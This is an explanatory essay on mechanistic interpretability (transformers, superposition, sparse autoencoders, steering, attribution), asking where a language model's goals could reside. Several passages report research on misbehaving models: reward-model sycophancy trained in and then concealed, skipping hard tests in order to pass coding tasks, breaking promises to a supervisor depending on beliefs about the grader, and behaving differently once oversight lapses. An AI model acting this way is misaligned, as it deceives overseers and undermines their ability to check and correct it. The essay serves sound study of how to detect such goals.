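# Do a Language Model's Goals Lie in Its Features, Its Computations or Neither?

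## What a goal inside a language model could be

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers train it first on an enormous body of writing and then, to turn it into an assistant, on examples and scores. They design this training, but they do not choose what the network learns from it and mostly do not know what it has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out, by examining the numbers inside a trained network and working out how they produce its outputs. The tools that matter most here are sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into a list of concepts, and transcoders, which help researchers draw attribution graphs that trace how some of those concepts lead to others and finally to an output.

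Both sets of tools bear on what it would mean for such a network to have a goal, which is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one. People want to know whether a model that behaves well does so for the right reasons, and those reasons involve goals. But it isn't obvious how to recognize a goal among billions of numbers. It might be one of the concepts on the list, or something the network does with a concept. Or it might have no particular location, just as a person's stubbornness has none.

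### The parts of a transformer

Almost all the models at issue are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each vector passes through a stack of blocks (OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96), and every block adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the blocks communicate only by reading from it and adding to it.

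A block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron). If h is the vector that enters the block at some token position, the arithmetic is

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it this way and leave out a rescaling step that changes little for present purposes. Applying the two lines again and again shows that the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that the layers have added so far. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take it apart and ask what each layer put in. The vector that a model computes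 at a given layer and token position is an activation.

Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. To set how much position t draws on an earlier position t′, the head takes the dot product of the query at t and the key at t′, divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds it to the stream at t. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where information comes from, can be separated from the values, which determine what information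 is moved.

An attention head in layer 3 can draw only on what the earlier positions held at layer 3, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. It cannot use what layer 40 computed about an earlier word, even though that computation has already been done.

MLP layers work within a single position. Their formula is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The function σ is a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design sets negative numbers to zero. W₂ then shrinks the result to the vector's original length. The numbers in the expanded vector are the neurons. Roughly, attention gathers the relevant material at one position, and the MLP layer combines and refines it and adds facts that the network has stored.

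### Why single neurons rarely stand for single concepts

Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, so looking for a goal can't simply start with a search for the right neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The individual entries of the residual stream are no easier to read, since one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream also has to carry the results of many more MLP neurons than it has dimensions, about a hundred times as many by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, as Elhage and colleagues calculate.

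The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) worked out on very small networks. On this account, a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space and packs in more directions than the space has dimensions. A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could place three concepts in it at 120 degrees to one another and read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer exactly. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the right concepts appear at half strength. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works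 as long as the concepts seldom occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has enormously many nearly perpendicular directions, and any two of them interfere with each other much less than two of the directions in the plane do.

Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Other researchers have shown that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and the methods that recover readable directions can succeed where there is no superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats the geometry it found in small networks as much less certain to carry over than the basic phenomenon. Rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own. A goal that affected nearly every answer a model gave would not be rare, so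 it may need a cleaner direction too.

In practice, researchers look for directions in activation space rather than neurons. For the tools above, a feature is a direction that a trained dictionary picks out. It is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name.

### Representing a goal and having one

Finding a feature for a concept shows, at most, that the model represents the concept. A language model can represent a goal without having it, just as a journalist who covers a political party can describe in great detail what the party wants without wanting any of it.

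Developers often train an assistant using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores well. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn about them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of this kind. One was that reward models give recipes higher marks for including chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. After this stage, an automated interviewer could get the model to talk about the biases. The researchers then trained the model to favour answers that exploit them, and it did so more often, including for five biases that they had kept out of this second round. After a last round of training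 in concealment, the result was a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. Its objective was reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever it believes the reward models in its training rate highly.

In an idealised version of the two stages, the first produces an informed model and the second a sycophantic model. Both can explain what reward models like, but only the sycophantic model adds chocolate when asked for an onion soup recipe. Since both models have the concept of what reward models prefer, the concept's presence alone cannot be what gives one of them the goal. The real first-stage model was less clear-cut, because it already applied the held-out biases at some rate, perhaps by chance or perhaps because training on descriptions of a habit encourages the habit.

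A model can represent a goal without having it, and its behaviour can also serve a goal that it does not represent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a blog post from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), contains both cases. In the first, a model may reason at length about the process that grades it, then go against the grader's preferences in favour of other values. In the second, a model may cheat on coding tasks through a narrow learned trick, such as always marking the difficult tests to be skipped, and never reason about reward at all. The trick helps it score highly, but the model need not contain any representation of a high score.

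Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that describing the world and valuing it arise together, because an agent's goals determine which differences it represents. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all the routes as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has reason to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't. If they are right, a network might have a sharp concept of grader approval because approval mattered in its training, and the concept would then be some evidence of the goal. This objection to separating description from value is stronger for models that learn mainly by acting and being scored than for the informed model, which got its concept from documents before anyone trained it to act on them.

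### Four tests

To count as a goal, an internal state has to do more than stand for the right thing, and two recent papers explain most of what else is needed. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) propose that goals control rational behaviour and that they are compositional, meaning that they combine systematically with one another and with knowledge. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four aspects of what researchers mean when they call an internal state a representation: whether the state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. Four tests follow from these papers. None is a strict requirement, and Abel and Ho say that their two properties are not meant as necessary and sufficient conditions.

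The easiest test to run is for decodability, meaning whether an observer can read the content of the supposed goal off the model's activations. The usual method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts whether some property is present. A positive result depends on the probe as well as the model. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina contain the information that a cat is in view, but in a form that takes much further processing to extract. A sufficiently powerful decoder could detect the cat from those signals, but this would be little evidence of what the next stage of the visual system can read there. In their terms, the researcher with a probe is an external user of the representation, and what an external user can extract may be of no use to the system itself.

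The state must therefore pass a test of use, which means it has to affect what the system does. Neuroscientists say that a certain area of the monkey's brain represents the direction of motion partly because interfering with that area changes the monkey's judgements about moving dots. In a language model, the equivalent is steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs and watching what changes. Baker and colleagues warn that a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format and still have no causal effect. The effect must also be the one that the state's content would lead us to expect, because a large enough change to an activation will disrupt almost anything the model does. Similarly, a stroke may stop a frog from catching prey even if the damaged tissue did not represent prey.

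Whether a representation counts as a goal also depends on what uses it. Baker and colleagues allow that a representation can serve a subsystem, the whole agent or an outsider. When the informed model continues a text about reward models, the part of the network that predicts such texts surely uses the concept of reward-model preferences. For a goal, the use that counts is in choosing answers about unrelated subjects, such as soup.

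A third test, recombination, comes from Abel and Ho, and it separates goals from habits. A person who aims to run the Boston marathon and also aims to avoid injury will lengthen her training runs gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch without being separately trained to, because stretching follows from her goal and the new fact. Psychologists use this property in devaluation experiments. They let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, move the water, and see whether the rat still runs to the old place. If it stops after minimal training, they take this as evidence of a goal. Combining goals also differs from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that follows one path to collect a big cheese and a small blue one, and another path to collect the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two paths may lead the rat straight to the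 big cheese, missing both small ones, whereas a rat with the combined goal would plan a route past all three.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a devaluation experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key on every run. When the researchers removed the door, so that the key had no use, the model picked it up on 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Most of the key-fetching therefore depended on what the key could do. The rest looks more like a habit, an attraction to keys whether or not they are useful. The researchers stated the goal in the prompt, so the result concerns how the model pursues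 an assigned goal, not whether it has goals of its own.

The last test is persistence, which means that the goal is still there when nothing is expressing it. A person training for a marathon still has that goal while she sleeps. Neither paper lists persistence as a separate condition, but Baker and colleagues discuss cases that bear on it. Neurons that support working memory may hold information that never affects behaviour because the occasion to use it never comes, yet we can still say that the memory system uses it. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has a stored pattern that does little until she learns the language. Such cases put persistence in some tension with the test of use, because an idle goal has no effects to measure. It therefore makes sense to test what the state would do if the occasion arose.

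A transformer's activations exist only while it is processing a text. Within a conversation, later positions can draw on earlier ones through attention, but the activations are gone when the conversation ends. Only the weights, which are the fixed numbers that training produced, and any text that someone feeds back in carry over. A standing goal, one that a system has even when nothing it is doing expresses it, can therefore survive between conversations only in the weights, as a readiness to produce certain activations in the right circumstances. A state that fails the test can still be a goal, since people have goals that last for a minute, and a model may have a goal for the length of one task.

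### Three candidate answers

A goal could be a represented concept. On this view, a model has a goal when it has a feature, or a small group of features, that represents the thing aimed at and is active in the right circumstances. This could explain the difference between the informed model and the sycophantic one. Both have the concept, but in the informed model it is active when the conversation turns to reward models, while in the sycophantic model it is also active when the conversation is about soup. Or perhaps the sycophantic model has an additional concept, closer to "what I am to bring about" than to "what reward models like". Either way, a sufficiently good list of features, with a record of when each is active, would contain the goal.

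The second candidate is a computation that uses the concept. On this account, something is a goal because of its role in the process that selects an answer. The sycophantic model combines "this is a recipe" with "reward models favour chocolate in recipes" and, as a result, raises the probability of the word "chocolate". The informed model could have both concepts active at once but lack the step that connects them to the output. The two models would then differ in the connections between features, not in the features themselves. Finding the goal would require tracing the steps from a representation of the situation, through the thing aimed at, to the choice of means.

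A third possibility is that a goal is a disposition of the whole system, meaning a stable tendency to act in certain ways across circumstances, whatever mechanism inside the system produces it. Philosophers who hold the corresponding view about human beliefs and desires are called dispositionalists. On this view, the sycophantic model has its goal because it adds the chocolate, would add the film recommendation or the superfluous decimal place if reward models were biased toward them, and would stop if it came to believe that reward models no longer favored such additions. Many different mechanisms could produce this pattern, including one too tangled for anyone to describe, and the model would have the same goal in every case.

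### The same behaviour for different reasons

The choice between these answers would matter little if a model's goals could be inferred from its behaviour. Observers can often infer an animal's goals this way because they start with a good guess about its drives, and feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that there is no such list for language models, and that it is unclear what drives they have, if any. When a model is only conversing, there is also no firm line between what it does and what it says. Arghal and colleagues add the most important worry for safety, which is that a system with the wrong goals may behave well whenever good behaviour serves those goals.

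*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper behind the OpenAI and Apollo post, shows that one behaviour can have two very different explanations. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it believes its grader rewards will act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs of two copies of a model by fine-tuning each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but cannot finish without it.

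The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewards task completion, and 9 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of belief about the grader thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78, but an observer who saw only the late checkpoint's 9 per cent would have called it a fairly honest model. The early checkpoint broke its promise far less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The comparison between checkpoints also assumes that the fine-tuning instilled the beliefs about equally in both.

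How an inspector should check a model's motives depends on which answer is right. If goals are concepts, the inspector can list the model's concepts, and a thorough list with nothing worrying on it is reassuring. If goals are computations, the inspector also has to trace what a suspicious concept contributes to the answers that matter, and a trace on one prompt may not hold for the next. If goals are dispositions of the whole model, the experiment with the promise is already the right kind of evidence, and looking inside the model is useful when it helps predict what the model would do in untested circumstances.

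Some of those circumstances are very hard to set up. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Both respond to the documents in the same way as long as there is a grader to satisfy. They behave differently when oversight can no longer constrain them.

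## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into a list of concepts

If a goal is a represented concept, an inspector needs a list of the concepts that the model represents. Nobody can write that list in advance, so researchers derive one from the model's activations by training a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE covers one place in the model, often the residual stream at a chosen layer. It approximates each activation there as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The set is called the dictionary, and the directions in it are called features.

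### From an activation to a few features and back

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, sets out the original design. In slightly simpler notation, it is

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, and ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per feature, and a feature's score is the dot product of its row with x, plus an adjustable threshold from b. Applying ReLU to the scores gives the sparse code f, a long list of feature activations that are nearly all zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant vector c to produce the reconstruction x̂.

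Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with many more features than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct every activation from an arbitrary set of directions. Researchers also fix the length of each direction at one, or weight the penalty by length. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny feature activations with very long directions. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K highest scores for each activation.

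The language model doesn't change during this process, and nobody gives the SAE a list of concepts to look for. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 numbers. The dictionaries started with 46,080 features, and one standard SAE used about 69 of them on an average token.

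### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the model uses the first to represent red and the second to represent triangles. An SAE has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). When the model reads about a red triangle, its activation is (3, 4).

Two different codes rebuild this activation exactly, since 3d₁ + 4d₂ = (3, 4) and 5d₃ = (3, 4). The reconstruction error is zero both times, so the penalty settles the matter. If λ is 0.1, the first code costs 0.7 and the second costs 0.5. Training therefore favours the single feature d₃. An encoder that produces the cheaper code is

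f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − (3/4)x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − (4/3)x₁)

f₃ = ReLU((5/3)x₁ + (5/4)x₂ − 5)

For the red triangle, this gives 0, 0 and 5. For something red that isn't a triangle, with activation (3, 0), it gives 3, 0 and 0. For a triangle of another colour, with activation (0, 4), it gives 0, 4 and 0. The decoder rebuilds all three activations exactly.

The SAE reconstructs the activation correctly, but its list is misleading because it contains one concept, "red triangle", while the model represented red and triangle separately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns of this outcome and of the opposite one, in which a punctuation feature splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for the general category that the model may use.

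In this example, the feature for red is active for red squares and red circles but not for red triangles. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it could mislead someone looking for a goal. Suppose an SAE trained on the sycophantic model has one feature for reward-model preferences in general and another for chocolate in recipes. When the model writes a soup recipe, the general feature could be at zero even though the model is representing those preferences.

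Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. In the simplest test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs reconstructed the activations well but found almost none of the directions behind them. One of the three closely matched only 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions occurred more often than others, TopK's share fell to 43 per cent, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most frequent directions.

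Part of the explanation is mathematical. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves under idealised assumptions that many dictionaries can reach zero reconstruction error, including some that contain none of the true directions. Training can also get stuck. In the paper's two-dimensional example, one feature is active for both of two unrelated concepts and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while a second feature is never active. The reconstruction is poor, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves it, as long as the first feature stays active for both concepts.

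More data helps with some of this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reaches much of the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million. Separate training runs need considerably more data to produce the same features.

### How a feature gets its label

After training, a feature is a direction without a name. To label it, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. *DECODE* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and so seems to represent mathematics. There are too many features to label by hand, so a language model usually does this work. It receives a few of the top passages (Braun and colleagues used five) and writes a short description. Another model then uses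 the description to predict where the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score.

The passages that activate a feature most may not be typical of those that activate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, which also samples passages from every quarter of the feature's range. It also tests the label on difficult negatives, where the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. Sampling the whole range would matter when comparing the informed model with the sycophantic one. If a feature for reward-model preferences were labeled from its top passages alone, it would probably get the same label in both models, because texts about reward models would fill those passages and any weaker activity on soup would be missed.

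A feature can also score well and still miss most of what its label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new passages that should activate a feature and checked whether they did. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the way the new passages began may have caused the zero. Absorption is also hard to catch, because a feature with arbitrary exceptions can look coherent when researchers examine it alone.

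Labels don't reliably distinguish features, either. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and had labelled 101 features "plural nouns". Some of this repetition may be harmless, since features at different layers could carry the same content forward. But the experts' notes show that some of the 101 were specific to algebra or scientific writing, and others predicted particular verbs such as "are".

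McCann cites earlier work which found that automatic labels score about as well for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, as for SAEs trained on real models. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that SAEs whose directions have barely moved from their random starting points come close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own concepts.

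Even an accurate label does not establish what the feature does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that only an intervention can show this.

### What the loss leaves out

The standard loss depends only on the activation, its reconstruction and the sparse code, not on what later layers do with the activation. Including a direction lowers the loss if it accounts for enough of the variation in activations, whether or not the model uses that variation.

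Suppose the first number in an activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and later layers use only the second. Leaving out the first adds 100 to the average squared error, while leaving out the second adds 1. An SAE with room for only one would keep the first, even though later layers don't use it.

Braun and colleagues found that a standard SAE for GPT-2 small faithfully reproduced variation in the activations that hardly affected the model's predictions. They took the direction along which the activations entering layer 10 vary most. At every position after the first, they replaced the activation's component in this direction with the component from an unrelated text. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, was only 0.01, lower than for any of the next 29 directions in order of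 variance. The standard SAE also had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from the direction, while an SAE trained to take the model's outputs into account had 2.

### Training on the effect on outputs

That second SAE is a variant of Braun and colleagues' remedy, which is to train SAEs end to end. They put the reconstruction x̂ in place of x, run the rest of the model, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original probabilities y. The loss becomes

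L = KL(ŷ, y) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The SAE no longer has any reason to reproduce variation that doesn't affect the output. However, it may arrive at the right output by the wrong route, for example by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore tried another version, which also penalises differences from the model's original activations at later layers. They compared all three on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, choosing SAEs that do similar damage to the model's predictions when their reconstructions replace the real activations:

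| Training | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new versions need far fewer features, so many features in the standard dictionary contributed little to the model's predictions. The worry about the route was justified for the plain end-to-end version. Its activations at later layers were much further from the originals, and retraining it from a different random start produced quite different features. The version with the extra penalty largely avoided both problems. In automatic scoring, its features were at least as easy to interpret as the standard ones.

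The main practical drawback of end-to-end training is the extra computation. It took 2 to 3.5 times as long in these experiments, and Karvonen estimates that it can require ten times the computation or more, partly because researchers can't store activations once and reuse them for several SAEs. To reduce the computation, Karvonen trains an SAE in the standard way and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in prediction loss, and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training.

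The success of such a brief correction somewhat weakens the case that standard SAEs find the wrong features. Several other small adjustments brought similar gains, and combining them added little. Karvonen thinks this suggests that standard SAEs have a common, easily fixed error. On benchmarks that test whether features match known concepts, among other things, the corrected SAEs did better on some measures and worse on others.

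End-to-end training also has a limitation particularly relevant to goals. Braun and colleagues count a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the model's behaviour on the training distribution. A concept that changes the model's answers only in rare circumstances has little effect on the average KL divergence, even if it changes those answers greatly.

### Strong signals and important ones

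Even among the things a network uses, some take up much more of its activations than others. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that this can distort researchers' picture of what the network computes. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024).

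In the simplest experiment, a small network receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers two questions about them. The easy question is whether one particular input is 1, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The network learns to answer both perfectly on new inputs. In the last layer before the output, both answers have equivalent roles, because each can be read out in one linear step. But the easy answer explains more than half of the variance in that layer's activations, and the hard answer explains about 5 per cent.

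Someone studying the activations could easily miss the hard computation. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard one were no better than chance. Beating chance on the hard question required at least four directions. A common method of comparing networks by their activations also scored a network trained on both questions as very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

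Learning order is one cause of the gap. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways that aren't equivalent, which spreads the signal over more dimensions. Rare features also take up less variance than equally difficult common ones. Transformers show similar biases, but some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

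The 2024 paper extends the argument to SAEs, on the grounds that a squared-error loss gives priority to whatever has high variance. In the experiment above, leaving out the easy answer would increase the loss roughly ten times as much as leaving out the hard one. This is an inference from the form of the loss, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of features might well have room for both answers. But in the artificial tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs mainly found the most common directions, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

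A goal's signal tends to be weak when the model acquires the goal late in training and when the goal depends on combining several facts about the situation. The signal should be somewhat stronger if the goal influences most of the model's answers.

Lampinen and colleagues could reverse either of the network's answers by pushing the activations along the corresponding direction, which confirms that the network uses both directions. But researchers usually choose what to intervene on from candidates that an earlier analysis found, so they can confirm that a candidate matters without learning what the analysis missed.

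In the extreme case, activations might reveal almost nothing. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is systematic, but no simple readout recovers the content. Lampinen and colleagues mention it to show what is possible in principle. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, so there may be reason to expect trained networks to use more readable formats.

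### One list for a whole turn

An ordinary SAE produces a separate list for every token. With 128 active features per token, a 300-token answer yields 38,400 entries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes many SAE features as "boring" because they concern syntax or the choice of particular words. Someone investigating a model's motives is more likely to care about properties of the whole answer.

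*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over one turn of a conversation and trains an otherwise ordinary SAE to reconstruct the average. Signals that change from token to token tend to cancel out, and those that last through the turn remain. The paper applies this method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 128 of which are active for each turn.

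In one of their examples, the model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. (The correct answer is 88.) The ordinary SAE's top features concern digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE has an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". But if the model nearly always gets such puzzles wrong, a feature that detected only the puzzles would have the same top examples and could get the same label. Checking whether the feature is also active when the model answers 88 would help to distinguish the two possibilities. Another active feature, for confidently stated mathematical errors, has more varied examples, including a claim that 119 is a prime below 100, so it is harder to explain as a detector of one kind of puzzle.

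In a broader test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared lists of features with a 24-part summary of each turn. It judged the turn-averaged list more complete than a per-token list 79.7 per cent of the time. The per-token features were better for picking out the right turn from ten candidates, with 95.0 per cent accuracy against 73.9, because they preserve distinctive details. Language models wrote the labels and summaries and judged the results, and the judgements were somewhat sensitive to how the test was set up. When the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, Sonnet favoured neither list more often than chance, but the turn-averaged features did better in all three other setups.

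Averaging can hide goals that last only a moment. A signal with strength 10 at a single token in a 300-token turn adds only about 0.03 to the average. Averaging also erases the order of events, so a feature associated with incorrect answers might reflect a cause of the mistake or something the model detected only after making it.

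## Which represented concepts change what a model does

A list of features shows what a model represents at a given moment, but many of those features don't affect its answer. If the sycophantic model's goal is a represented concept, that concept should affect its answers to many kinds of request. To find features that affect the output, researchers change features and watch what happens to it, estimate each feature's contribution from gradients, or examine the weights that connect features to later layers.

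### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a prompt, a feature and a strength. At some layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α is the strength, and lets the model continue generating text. The researcher then compares this text with what the model writes without steering. For example, Anthropic steered Claude Haiku 3.5 with a feature connected with children speaking. When asked its age, the model normally writes that it is an AI, but with this feature turned up it wrote that it was five.

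The strength of steering is hard to choose, since a weak push may do nothing and a very strong one makes the model repeat a single word. Researchers can also remove a feature, which is called ablation. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that ablation understates what a feature does, because the model can often recover the same information from another token. Steering avoids this problem by adding signal, but it may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

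### Detecting and pushing

A feature's label usually comes from the text that activates it, but that text may reveal little about how the feature affects the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly reflect what the model has read, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. For each feature, they list the 20 words its direction would promote most if fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear on this list. The output score measures how probable the top word on the list becomes when they steer strongly with the feature on a neutral prompt.

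In Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, a layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When the researchers steered hard with it, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When they steered with it, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

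The "primary" feature affected the output by changing what the model seemed to have read. A feature for reward-model preferences could work the same way in the informed model. Turning it up might make the model talk about reward models, as if the user had raised the subject, without making it add chocolate to anything.

Few features score high on both measures. Input features dominate the first half of the model and output features the last third. Choosing features by output score makes steering more effective. On the AxBench benchmark, discarding features with low output scores raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The paper's headline gain, two- to threefold, is measured against the lower scores published with AxBench.

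The output score is high for features that promote particular words. A goal like reward-model sycophancy would favour "chocolate" in one answer and a film title in another, so its feature might not promote any fixed set of words. Features in the middle layers tend to score low on both measures, but they may be more interesting to anyone looking for a goal.

### Attribution to an output

An SAE for a large model can have two million features, far too many to steer one at a time. Attribution estimates the effect of all of them at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start with a prompt and a completion, which is the text that the model wrote in reply. At each token of the prompt they compute

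δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many other prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss on the completion changes with each number in a. A lower loss means a more probable completion. If g · d is −0.2 and (a − ā) · d is 3, then δ is 0.6, so resetting the feature to its average level should raise the loss by about 0.6.

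A feature gets a high attribution score only if it is unusually active and the completion is sensitive to it. The gradient alone would also pick out features that could have produced the completion but were inactive. To isolate one behaviour, the researchers sample two completions from the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. They subtract the second completion's attribution scores from the first's and average the differences over many prompts.

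The formula assumes that the gradient stays about the same from a to ā. Suppose a feature has its full effect at any level above 2, and its current level is 10. Small changes in the level don't affect the output, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero, even though removing the feature would eliminate its effect.

### Reading the weights into later layers

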